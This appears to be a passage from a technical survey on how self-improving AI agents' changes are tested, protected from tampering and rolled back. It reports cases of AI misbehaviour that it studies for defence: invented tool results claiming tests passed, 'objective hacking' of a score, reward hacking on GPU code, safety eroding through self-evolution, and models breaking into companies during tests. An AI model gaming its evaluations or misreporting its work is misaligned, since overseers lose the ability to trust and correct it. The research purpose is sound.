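If a candidate wins 70% of its 8 disagreements on average, its real gain is about 8 percentage points on 40 tasks. A greedy gate would accept it 81% of the time. PACE would accept it only if it won all 8, which happens about 6% of the time. PACE would need about 40 disagreements on average to gather enough evidence, or 200 tasks if the versions keep disagreeing on one task in five. Running just the candidate on 200 tasks would cost nearly $1,200 at the testing costs Zhang and colleagues estimated for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

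For smaller gains, more testing may not help at all. With multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, the total tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of its disagreements. The edit kept by Fan and colleagues' model won only about 57%, since 15.5% of paired episodes on the held-out tasks changed from failure to success and 11.9% changed the other way. If the disagreements were independent, an edit like this would have at most a 22% chance of ever reaching a total of 20 with PACE's bets, however many tasks the gate used.

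The remedy is to make smaller bets. With multipliers of 1.13 and 0.87, the same edit would pass after about 350 disagreements on average, or roughly 1,300 pairs of episodes. Anyone using such a gate should therefore first decide the smallest gain worth detecting, then choose the bets and the number of tests to match. ZayxShawn says a gate like PACE is the wrong choice when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one does more harm than accepting a bad change. In a trial with a milder harmful instruction, the gain was 18 points with the greedy gate and 14 with PACE.

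SAGE's higher final scores suggest that a strict acceptance test can be worthwhile when many proposed edits are harmful. Preventing later rounds from building on a harmful edit may matter more than missing a few gains. However, Wang and colleagues tested this in a loop with a single incumbent, where any accepted edit affects all later rounds.

Strict gates may also block changes that are useful only because later improvements build on them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent had two low-scoring ancestors. The system's archive kept them, but any of the gates in this section would probably have rejected them. Sengupta makes a small allowance for such changes by giving a rejected configuration another chance in a later round if it produced a strong patch.

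An operator could go further by keeping every working version in an archive and applying the strict test only when choosing which one to deploy. The error budget would then cover a few finalists instead of hundreds of edits. With five finalists, a 5% budget and the harmonic schedule, PACE's bets would require 10 to 14 straight wins on fresh tasks, compared with up to 25 when the same budget covers 200 candidates.

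## Choosing what to test and protecting the tests

A gate can only guarantee what its tests measure. If the bug-fixing agent's 50 tests only measure bug fixing, even a very strict statistical gate will accept a candidate that fixes more bugs but has also started writing passwords to its logs. The builder has to decide which abilities and safety properties to test, which tasks to hold back, who may read or change the tests, and when to replace them.

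*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes two loops in which passing the tests did not mean achieving the goal. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task it was supposed to learn. In the other study, a model judged its own answers and approved more and more of them, but its accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed the same.

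### Which abilities to test

The main tests should resemble the work the agent will do, in both subject and difficulty. Other tests should cover tasks the agent already handles well, so that the gate can count losses separately, as SAGE does. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) recommends testing each update on independent tasks, including both those it should change and those it should leave alone. In its experiments, average performance could rise while a few lineages lost abilities badly, so a good average over many runs doesn't guarantee that the version put into use has kept its abilities.

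The same work compared the validation scores used to decide which updates to keep with results on episodes the agent had not seen. The two agreed only about 56% of the time. If agreement means only that both gave the same answer on whether an update helped, random guessing would agree about half the time. More cautious acceptance rules reduced the number of setbacks but did not make validation better at telling good updates from bad ones.

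### Who may use which tasks

A proposer needs to read about failures to learn anything from them, so some tasks have to be open to it. The gate needs others, and a fair final score needs a third set that neither has used. Darzi and colleagues, whose loop ranked edits before running them, divided two benchmarks in this way:

| Set | HumanEval+ | Polyglot | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 16 tasks | 16 tasks | Training the formula that ranks edits |
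| Steering | 48 tasks | 64 tasks | Choosing parents, the archive and the agent to return |
| Held-out | 100 tasks | 145 tasks | Scoring the returned agent |

Only the held-out score is free of the selection bias described earlier, and only as long as nobody acts on it. If the researchers adjusted the loop after a disappointing result and ran it again, the held-out tasks would become part of the selection.

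The Darwin Gödel Machine was less strict about this separation, since the model that diagnosed failures could read the private tests for the same benchmark tasks that were later used to score the agents. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) uses a separate set of tasks to decide which changes to accept. Its agent reviews its own work, rewrites its written strategy, skills and procedures, and adopts the new text only if performance on the separate set does not fall. The paper calls this set held-out, but it is a gate set because it decides which changes survive, so the final score should come from other tasks.

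Many published results lack such a score. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and only 60% reported results on tasks that had played no part in selecting changes, checkpoints or settings. The true share may be lower. An AI assistant did the first round of classification, and people who checked a small random sample found a share of 45%.

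### Objective hacking in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine, sometimes invented tool calls and their results when its inputs were very long. For example, it would report that all tests had passed when none had run, and the agent later took the report as true. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this fault. They replaced the usual benchmark score with one from 0 to 2 that rewarded agents for making real tool calls and no invented ones. They tested each agent on three tasks and ran the search for 150 rounds.

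One agent scored 1.67 and had made real progress. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, but it had not solved the problem. Its last edit raised the score without producing the behaviour the score was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. A gate that kept the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the second agent over the first.

The score did not show the problem. Sakana AI, which built the system with university researchers, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the developers found it by reading the edit itself, because the archive records every change along each lineage. The company says this case was easy to detect but that preventing such behaviour will take more work.

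The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents during self-modification, and objective hacking happened more often when the functions were left visible. Hiding the scoring code therefore helps, but it is not enough, because a loop that keeps whatever scores well can reach a bad edit by trial and error. An instruction is not enough either, since the edit in this case broke an explicit one.

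### Putting the evaluation out of reach

The system must not be able to edit its own evaluation, and file permissions or a separate machine should enforce this. The protection should cover everything that affects the verdict: the tests, the expected answers, the program that calculates the score, the rule that compares scores, and the records they rely on. If the bug-fixing agent's own code wrote the log that the gate used to count passed tests, an edit to the logging could change the score without changing any fixes. A separate program should run the tests and write that log.

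Zhang and colleagues suggest going further by giving the system a part that it cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Their experiments used simpler protections. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated environments) with strict time limits and could edit only their own Python code.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built the separation into the acceptance rule. Their system, AIDE², improves an agent that does machine-learning research, such as training a better image classifier. The agent sees a public score while it works, and it stops when a fixed amount of money runs out. It then submits one solution, which a separate process scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over a fixed set of tasks.

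A rewrite replaces the current version only if it gets a higher grade. The agent can change how it searches, what it remembers and which solution it submits, but it cannot change this rule. Every version has the same budget, so a rewrite can't get a higher grade by using more resources.

In an eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Srikanth's team had developed by hand over two years. That hand-built agent also wrote the rewrites in this run. The seven acceptances are weak evidence of improvement, since Chen and colleagues calculate that 99 worthless proposals would produce about four acceptances if scores varied by luck alone. The grades are not neutral evidence either, because they were used to choose which rewrites to keep and the agent writing the rewrites could read them, though the agent under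 revision could not.

The better evidence comes from four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the run. On all four, the final agent matched or beat the hand-built one. An earlier version, accepted at step 47, did better than the final agent on two of the four, so the gains did not increase steadily. One of the four, a weather-forecasting problem, was a single task run three times per agent.

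Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking on a kind of task that the run had never used. Agents had to speed up small pieces of GPU code and could see only how fast each piece ran by itself. The researchers then put the code into full training programs to check whether it was still faster. The starting agent failed this check in 21 of 38 cases (55%), the final agent in 12 (32%) and the hand-built agent in 15 (39%). With so few cases, the drop in failures during the run is suggestive, and the final agent's lead over the hand-built one is small.

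The separation was incomplete, because the agent's code could affect its own private score. On one task, the private scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The final agent contains a patch that prevents the crash. Srikanth and colleagues note with interest that the system repaired the faulty evaluation instead of exploiting it, but part of the rise in the grade may come from the repair. When a candidate affects the evaluation, even helpfully, it is safer for people to fix the fault themselves and then score both versions again.

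### When the tests are wrong

A protected test can still be wrong. Each problem in SWE-bench, the benchmark of real bug reports that most of these loops use, comes with two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and passes once the bug is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. A correct fix can fail if a test is too narrow, for instance if it accepts only one exact wording of an error message when the bug report didn't specify the wording. A test can also be too broad and check behaviour that the report never mentioned.

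SWE-bench Verified was supposed to remove such problems. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and 500 were kept. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions.

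That is 82 problems, or about one in six of the full 500. The rate among the other 362 is probably much lower, because OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty. The result still matters a lot for a self-improvement loop, because the loop learns from the same kind of failure. Suppose a gate has 60 tasks, 10 of them faulty, and the agent solves 45 of the 50 sound ones. It then has 15 failures, 10 of them caused by faulty tests. A proposer that reads the logs of those failures will spend most of its effort trying to fix things that already work.

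Faulty tests can also make the gate choose the worse candidate. Suppose one candidate solves two more of the sound tasks, while another passes four more of the faulty ones because it has become better at guessing the wording and names that the original programmers chose. The second scores higher, so the gate selects it. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct answer.

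A new benchmark may have the same faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement and later found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's report *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Before relying on a test set, a builder can have people check a sample of the tasks that strong agents keep failing and a few they pass suspiciously easily.

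Even with a sound test, evaluators must decide how to count runs in which the agent cheats. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

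How cheating is scored can also decide whether a candidate is accepted. Suppose the incumbent solves 30 of 60 tasks, or 50%, and the candidate solves 28 properly and cheats on 6. The candidate scores 57% if cheating counts as success, 52% if the gate drops those six tasks, and 47% if cheating counts as failure. Only the last rule rejects it. The builder should choose the rule before seeing any results, and counting cheating as failure has the advantage of never rewarding it.

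### Graders that share a blind spot

Many tasks have no automatic check, so another language model grades the answers. A fresh set of tasks doesn't help much if the final grader makes the same mistakes as the gate's. Chen and colleagues show how the error carries over. Let $b$ be the amount by which the gate's grader overrates a version, and let $\lambda$ measure how far the final grader shares that bias, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If the final grader's other errors average out, then

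$$\text{measured gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda\, E[b(S_{\text{final}}) - b(s_0)],$$

where $s_0$ is the first version and $S_{\text{final}}$ the last. Suppose the gate's grader favours long answers, and each of 10 accepted edits makes the answers longer, adding one undeserved point. If the final grader rewards length half as strongly, it will overstate the total gain by 5 points.

Using a grader from another company may not reduce $\lambda$ to zero. In the study where a model judged its own answers, models from other families accepted the same wrong answers. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing graders with a reference whose errors have a different source, such as a program that can check the claimed property, an expert panel with measured agreement, or a fixed set of answers with known labels.

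### When to replace the tests

Tests become less useful over time because the loop gradually adapts to tasks it meets in every round, models may learn public tasks in training, and a successful agent eventually solves nearly everything in the set. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026), which presents a method for getting past this point, explains that progress slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. A strict gate stops accepting improvements even sooner. With the bets used by PACE, the paired gate from the previous section, a candidate needs at least eight wins, so it can't replace an incumbent that fails only five tasks.

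However, scores from different tests are not comparable. If the agent fixes 60% of the old bugs and 70% of the new ones, the new bugs may be easier. The problem is worse if the loop can change its own evaluator, because scores can then rise just because the standard changed. A simple remedy is to run the current version and at least one much older version on both test sets when the tests change. Chen and colleagues also describe a system in which a new evaluator has to pass a fixed outside check before it can replace the old one. This check keeps the evaluators comparable, but it doesn't make the work graded by one comparable with the work graded by another.

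### Safety as a separate condition

If a gate adds safety and performance into one score, a large enough gain in bug-fixing can offset a loss in safety. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, separates the two in its model of the loop. One quantity measures how useful a candidate appears, and another represents the evidence of safety and authorisation required before the system commits the change. The survey assumes only that a selection process which leaves out a safety requirement can keep changes that violate it, not that usefulness and safety conflict.

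Experiments give good reason for the separate condition. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm, and look for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and wrote down strategies it had learned. On a benchmark of requests for harmful software, the agent refused 99.4% before the exercise and 54.4% afterward with its notes in view. The share it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

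In the workflow experiment, an automatic optimiser tried 20 rounds of changes to improve results on short programming exercises. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow made three attempts at each task and combined them into one answer. This looked innocent, but the combining step could favour the most detailed attempt, and a more detailed answer to a request for harmful code is more harmful.

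Tools that agents build for themselves pose a different risk, because they can be insecure. When eight leading models built a tool for a harmless task and then reused it where security mattered, an average of 65.5% of the 25 test cases ended unsafely. The experiment had no earlier score for comparison, so it shows that agents make insecure tools, not that they get worse over time. That is still reason enough to check each tool for vulnerabilities before a self-improving system adds it to itself.

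The memory result left open whether the content of the notes caused the loss or whether any long addition to the input would have done the same. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Seven models collected experience only from harmless tasks, on websites and in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests from three benchmarks. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose in all 21 comparisons. On BrowserART, a test for web agents, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some increases are small enough to be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain all 21.

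For the control, Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. In a version of the test where agents kept learning as they worked, GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART rose from 37% to 51% with experience but only to 38% with the instructions, so the content of the experience was responsible. Notes from successful tasks explain how to do things and contain almost nothing about when to refuse. No model returned to its original level of safety as it kept learning, and retrieving more notes at a time reduced safety further.

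These models are old, and current ones may refuse more reliably. The agents in the memory experiments also had no safety gate, so the results indicate what a gate has to catch but not how well one would work. Safety does not always get worse. AIDE² seems to have reduced reward hacking without selecting for it, so a builder has to measure safety to know whether it has improved or declined.

Later repairs only partly worked. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below 99.4%. Zhao and colleagues found that adding memories of past refusals made agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests. The safety tests should therefore include harmless requests that look risky, so that an agent can't pass by refusing everything.

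### Small losses that add up

Safety scores vary a little from one run to the next, so a builder might allow a candidate to score up to one percentage point below the incumbent. Suppose the first version refuses 95% of harmful requests and each accepted change lowers that rate by exactly one point. After 20 accepted changes, the agent refuses only 75%, yet every candidate passed the safety test because each was compared only with the version it replaced.

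A second comparison catches this. Let $S$ be the safety score and let the anchor be a fixed earlier version. The gate can require both

$$S(\text{candidate}) \ge S(\text{incumbent}) - 1 \quad \text{and} \quad S(\text{candidate}) \ge S(\text{anchor}) - 3.$$

In the example, the first three changes pass and the fourth fails at 91%. The anchor should be a version that people have reviewed thoroughly, and only people should be able to move it. If the loop moved the anchor forward automatically, the slow decline would begin again.

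An anchor would still be needed even if the tolerance were zero. With 500 test requests and a refusal rate of 95%, the standard error of a single score is about one point, so a real loss of one point will often go unnoticed. Repeated losses add up, but the error in comparing the latest version with the anchor stays about the same size, so a total loss of 20 points would be easy to detect.

It is safer for the gate to require evidence that any loss is below the limit than to reject a candidate only on clear evidence of harm, because under the second rule a tiny test set will let almost everything through. If the candidate and anchor both refuse 95% of requests, testing each version on 500 requests gives 95% confidence that the true loss is no more than about 2.3 points. With 50 requests each, that upper bound rises to about 7 points, so the candidate would fail a three-point limit only because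 it was tested on too few requests.

Safety can also decline suddenly. When Shao and colleagues let two models train themselves, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. But the safety of a simulated customer-service agent with a memory was stable for 50 rounds, then collapsed by round 60. The agent had received a high rating after granting one unreasonable refund, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. A loop that runs its safety tests only after every tenth accepted change could build several generations on a change like that before the next test.

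### What no test set can certify

Critics object that no finite set of tests can certify a successor, least of all one more capable than the people and programs testing it. If an agent behaves safely in 1,000 independent tests, one can be 95% confident only that its rate of harmful behaviour is below about 0.3%, so it could still cause harm in about 300 of 100,000 tasks. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a more capable successor can take actions that nobody thought to test. The theoretical result on introspective programs described earlier also rules out any evaluator that judges every possible successor correctly.

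The objection is stronger if the successor can recognise a test. An agent that behaves well only when it detects one could pass all 1,000, and the 0.3% would be meaningless. Selection can favour such traits without anyone planning it. For example, the final AIDE² agent adds to every code-writing prompt a reminder that private data will decide the score, so robust solutions are better. The reminder is harmless and probably useful, but an agent whose good conduct depended on such a reminder might behave differently where there was no hidden score.

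One response is to use several independent tests. If each of two tests misses 10% of dangerous candidates and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 1%, but if they share a blind spot, they may still miss 10%. Independence therefore matters more than the number of tests, and two tests that use the same method with different questions are not very independent. Tests that closely imitate real work also make it harder for a candidate to recognize that it is being tested, though nobody can be sure that they prevent it.

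Human review can catch problems that every score misses, as it did with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Reviewers can manage to read seven accepted rewrites in eight days. But Srikanth and colleagues describe their evolved agents as complex and hard to interpret, and they can't tell which parts improve performance and which are left over from earlier steps. Reviewers will understand less as the code accumulates, so they need to read each change when it arrives.

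The most dependable safeguard is to limit what the loop may edit and what the agent may do. If a candidate can't change its permissions, reach the internet or alter its own evaluation, the tests don't have to rule out every harm those powers would allow. These limits also prevent some improvements, and they give much less protection when the loop retrains the model, because reviewers can't read a change to the weights the way they can read an edit to the scaffold.

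## Undoing a change after it has been accepted

Some faults appear only after a change has passed its tests and gone into use. A self-improving system therefore needs a way to remove accepted changes and a rule for deciding when to do so. One such rule, from the 1990s, depends only on how fast the system has earned reward since each change.

### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that can alter its own policy, the settings that determine how it acts. Before each change, it saves the old settings on a stack, a list from which a program always removes the newest item first. The learner occasionally checks whether its past changes have helped.

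Let $R(t)$ be the total reward earned by time $t$, and let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_k$ be the times of the changes still in force. After each check, the following must hold:

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_k)}{t-t_k}.$$

The learner must have earned reward faster since each change than since the change before it, and faster since the earliest change than over its whole life. The algorithm tests the newest change first. If that change fails, the algorithm restores the old settings and tests the change before it, stopping at the first change that passes.

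Suppose that at time 1,000 a learner has earned 100 units of reward, a rate of 0.100 per step. It made one change at time 400, when its total was 30, and another at time 800, when its total was 80. Since time 400 it has earned 70 units in 600 steps, a rate of 0.117, and since time 800 it has earned 20 units in 200 steps, a rate of 0.100. The algorithm undoes the newer change because the rate since that change, 0.100, is lower than the rate since the older one, 0.117. It keeps the older change because 0.117 is higher than the lifetime rate of 0.100.

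A change gets credit for everything that follows it, including rewards that later changes made possible. An early change that brings little reward by itself can therefore survive if later ones build on it. The time spent looking for changes also counts, so a learner that constantly modifies itself has to earn enough reward to make up for that time.

In one experiment, a learner searched for short programs that would guide an agent to a growing set of goals in a maze. After each success, it made the instructions in the successful program more likely to appear in later ones. With the algorithm that undoes changes, the learner needed 873,000 steps in total and kept 63 changes, compared with 1.82 million steps and 996 changes without it. Much of the benefit came from undoing changes that had fitted the learner too closely to an earlier goal. For example, after the learner found the fifth goal,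 its settings favoured that solution so strongly that the sixth goal was hard to find until the algorithm removed some of the changes.

Schmidhuber later called the Gödel machine, which has no rollback, theoretically much more powerful than the success-story algorithm, because that algorithm can only measure what past changes have done.

### What the reward rate cannot tell apart

In the example, the learner's rate fell from 0.125 between the two changes to 0.100 after the second. The second change may have been bad, or the tasks may have become harder at time 800. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases because it has only one history. Schmidhuber and colleagues concede that the algorithm makes little sense in an environment where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, because it would end up undoing every change.

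Luck is another possible cause. If rewards arrive one at a time and at random, a learner with a steady rate of 0.117 per step will earn about 23 in 200 steps, give or take 4 or 5, so a total of 20 is within the expected range.

The algorithm can also undo the wrong change. Suppose the change at time 400 contains a fault that starts to reduce reward only after time 800. The algorithm undoes the harmless newer change and keeps the faulty one. If the learner then earns only 0.05 per step, the faulty change will remain until time 2,000, when the rate since time 400 has fallen to the lifetime rate of 0.075.

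Running an unchanged copy of the system on the same tasks would show whether the tasks had become harder, but not which of several changes had caused a drop in performance. It would also roughly double the computation needed.

In one version of the design, the learner can postpone its own checks until it has received a chosen number of further rewards. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) presents this as a strength, because the learner can learn to wait until the figures are reliable. However, a bad change that made postponement more likely would also stay in force longer. The builder should keep the timing of these checks out of the learner's control, for the same reason that a loop should not edit its own tests.

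### Restoring, branching and removing one change

The simplest rollback restores a complete stored version. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes an agent whose prompts and search settings go through tests and a gradual release. The system can then return to the previous version if its safeguards fail. The agent keeps information between sessions only in versioned files, so restoring those files restores what it had learned. However, restoring an earlier version also removes every later change, so undoing the third of ten changes this way removes the seven after it as well.

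The search can branch again from an archived ancestor without the fault, while the archive keeps the later versions on record. People can still study the abandoned branch and reuse its ideas. But every descendant of the faulty version may carry the fault, so the operator has to stop the search from choosing any of them as a parent.

Removing one change and keeping the later ones would waste the least work, but it is the hardest to do safely. Suppose the bug-fixing agent gained its search tool in change 3. Change 5 rewrote the agent's instructions to rely on that tool, and change 7 deleted an older file-listing tool that seemed redundant. Removing only change 3 would leave the agent with instructions to use a missing tool and no other way to look for files.

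Even if the remaining code runs, nobody knows how well it works, because the gate accepted changes 4 to 10 in versions that had the search tool. Ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, and the loop has put only eleven of them into use. A version with one change removed is therefore a new candidate that has to pass the gate.

Undoing a single change can fail even when nothing has been built on it. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change that raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The old limit can't be worked out from the new one, so the system must save it before making the change. If a change inserts a filter into a sequence of filters, the system must also save their order. If a change makes several such edits, the system must reverse them starting with the last.

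For each of 600 tasks, the team had an open model write one self-change and a procedure for undoing it. Of the 478 changes that improved the agent, 197 (41%) failed the undo test, mainly because the language for writing undo procedures had no commands for restoring some parts of the system, such as filters, files and network connections. A solver with full information could repair only 48 of the 197 using the original commands, but 191 after the team added the missing ones.

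The test reversed each change immediately after making it, in a simplified model of an agent's software. This is the easy case, and reversal could well fail more often when several later changes have been made on top of the one being undone.

### Rules that fix one task and break another

An accepted change can also do its intended job while damaging something else. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues measured how often this happens among rules that agents write for themselves in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026). When an agent did badly on a task, it wrote a new rule for its own instructions. Where possible, a separate program then tested the rule by replaying up to three recorded failures and up to two protected cases, which were recorded sessions that had scored well on some measures. The rule passed if it raised the relevant score by at least 0.05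 on one failure and lowered no score on any replayed case by 0.05 or more.

The experiment used four models and three benchmarks covering work in apps, command-line tasks and customer service. Based on replays, the gate accepted about 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) had improved the failure that prompted them but harmed a protected case, and the other 172 had brought no improvement. So about a third of the rules that improved the original failure visibly harmed something else, and a gate that checked only that failure would have accepted them.

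The gate can easily miss harm because each test includes only two protected cases. A rule that breaks 5% of the tasks that used to work would have about a 10% chance of breaking at least one of two randomly chosen cases. Tayebati and colleagues therefore describe the 211 as detected conflicts and do not use them to estimate the total, and the accepted rules may include many more conflicts.

Some of the 211 may also be false alarms. The gate rejects a rule if any one of several scores drops, and the team did not measure how often a repeated replay would produce the same result. If the gate checked eight scores for a harmless rule and each had a 5% chance of dropping by luck, it would reject the rule about a third of the time. The study shows that fixing one failure is poor evidence that a rule is safe to keep, but the true rate of harm could be higher or lower than the study found.

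Agents with the harness scored higher than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. The team did not test agents that kept every rule without a gate, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from rejecting bad rules.

### When no single change is to blame

In one configuration, performance declined as accepted rules accumulated. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, GPT-5.6 Luna started 0.017 ahead of the unmodified agent and was 0.016 behind it by the last quarter of the run. Over the same period, the average number of active rules rose from 13 to 70, and each had passed the gate. The unmodified agent did the same tasks in the same order, so harder tasks can't explain the decline.

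Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have competed for the model's attention or conflicted with one another, but they could not tell which. The text the model read per turn rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the unmodified agent read, which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

This run is one of five for which the team reported performance over time. Three of the others showed no decline, and the fourth covered only ten tasks. If accumulation had no effect, at least one of five runs would still show a trend this strong about 10% of the time. The result is a good reason to watch for the problem, but it does not show how common the problem is.

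The harness retested all the active rules together on recorded cases to guard against this kind of decline, but the check missed it. One possible reason is that it replayed only sessions in which something had already gone wrong. Another is that it flagged drops of at least 0.05 on a single case, whereas this loss was smaller and spread over many tasks. A replay may also fail to reproduce how the agent searches through 70 rules in live use.

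Rolling back one faulty change doesn't help here, because removing any single rule might make almost no difference. The operator could instead compare the full set of rules with an earlier set on fresh tasks, and restore the earlier set if it does better. Removing rules in blocks would show whether a smaller set works just as well. A fixed limit on the number of active rules would also help, because each new rule would have to be more useful than an existing one.

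### What a rollback must restore, and what it cannot

If a rollback restores only the code, the faulty version can go on influencing the system through everything else it changed.

| Part to restore | Risk if the rollback leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Code and prompts | Old instructions may refer to tools that have changed or no longer exist |
| Memory | Notes from the faulty version continue to guide the restored one |
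| Weights | The old scaffold runs with a model that nobody tested it with |
| Tool permissions | Passwords and access rights granted for the removed change still work |
| The gate | Weakened tests or thresholds let the same fault back in |

Programs that the faulty version started may also still be running. Sah and colleagues have the system keep a receipt for each connection that a change opens, because a copy of the earlier state can't list connections that didn't exist yet.

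Changes to an agent's memory are hard to undo because a false note may also have spread to a summary or the current conversation. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether an agent answers questions after a rollback as if the later updates had never happened. Its system for storing and restoring versions of memory did substantially better on this test than an approach that relied on prompts alone.

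The gate needs particular care during a rollback. *Position* (2026), a paper on agents that keep changing after deployment, treats the gate's tests as versioned files, like the agent's tools, so weakened tests are easy to restore. But if someone has just written a test that catches the fault, restoring the old set would delete it, and the proposer could make the same mistake again. The operator should put the new test back and keep a record of what went wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) applies a similar idea within a single task, where an agent returns to an earlier state but keeps a written lesson.

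Restoring an agent's old version can't undo some of its effects outside the system. If the bug-fixing agent has posted a customer's password on a public site, the operator can change the password but can't retrieve the copies other people made. Nor does restoring the old version reverse an email, a payment or a break-in. Tayebati and colleagues list failures from irreversible actions among the harms that their gate can't exclude. It therefore makes sense to bar a newly accepted version from such actions, or to require a person's approval for each one.

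Restoring the old version also does not fix a later model trained on data that the faulty version generated. The developers would have to withdraw the later model or retrain it without the suspect data, which they can do only if they recorded where the data came from.

### Triggers, delay and rehearsal

An operator should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, because people who have just announced an improvement may be reluctant to give it up. Triggers might include a safety score falling below its fixed limit, a rise in failed tasks, or a complaint from outside.

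A sensitive trigger will sometimes fire by chance. One that checks a single score every day and fires whenever it falls two standard errors below normal will do so about eight times a year. These false alarms may be acceptable, because the operator can save a copy of the removed change and test it again. Rolling back a change can therefore require less evidence than accepting it, unless the change fixed something dangerous, such as a security hole.

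Rare faults can take a long time to appear. Suppose a change causes a serious failure in one task out of 1,000, and the agent handles 200 tasks a day. The first failure will come after about 5 days on average, or about 50 days if the operator gives the new version only a tenth of the tasks. In those 50 days, a loop running at the pace of AIDE², the research agent that accepted seven rewrites in eight days, would add about 44 more changes. A gradual release limits the daily harm, but if the loop keeps accepting changes during the release, there will be many more to undo.

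People may also be slow to notice or report a failure. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion in July 2026, about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In September, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. OpenAI and Google may have known about these intrusions before they disclosed them. Anthropic found three intrusions by its own models when it reviewed 141,000 past test runs, which it could not have done without stored logs.

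An operator who has never tried a rollback can't be confident that it will work. Sah and colleagues rehearse the undo procedure before accepting a change, starting from 20 ordinary states and 20 unusual ones, and require at least 19 successes in each group. A procedure that failed 15% of the time would meet both requirements only about 3% of the time. The operator can also restore a whole stored version on a separate machine, check that it still gets its old scores, and confirm that permissions granted after it was stored no longer work. The rehearsal also shows how long a restoration takes.

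### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It had also moved early training of its next model from November to January, to allow six more weeks for staffing and technical changes, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the training delay as a precaution and said no safety or security risk had caused it. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. That period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

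The announced measures held back new models and left existing ones in place, so they were not a rollback. In a rollback, Anthropic would have withdrawn a model already in use, returned to an earlier one, and examined whatever the withdrawn model had helped to build. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* covers, also stopped a candidate before its release, so it resembles rejecting a change rather than undoing one.

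The 14-day wait makes a later rollback easier, because a fault found during the wait lets the company withdraw the model before it contributes to any successor. If a fault takes months to find, as the rare failure in the earlier example might, developers would still have to trace everything the model had worked on after the wait ended.

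## Testing whether later generations are better at improving

An agent can score higher with every generation even if its improver, the part that chooses and writes the changes, never gets better. Researchers therefore have to test the improver separately, by giving an early version and a late one the same agent to improve. Only a handful of teams have done this. Their results suggest that an improver can get better, but none shows improvement speeding up.

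### Why a rising score is not enough

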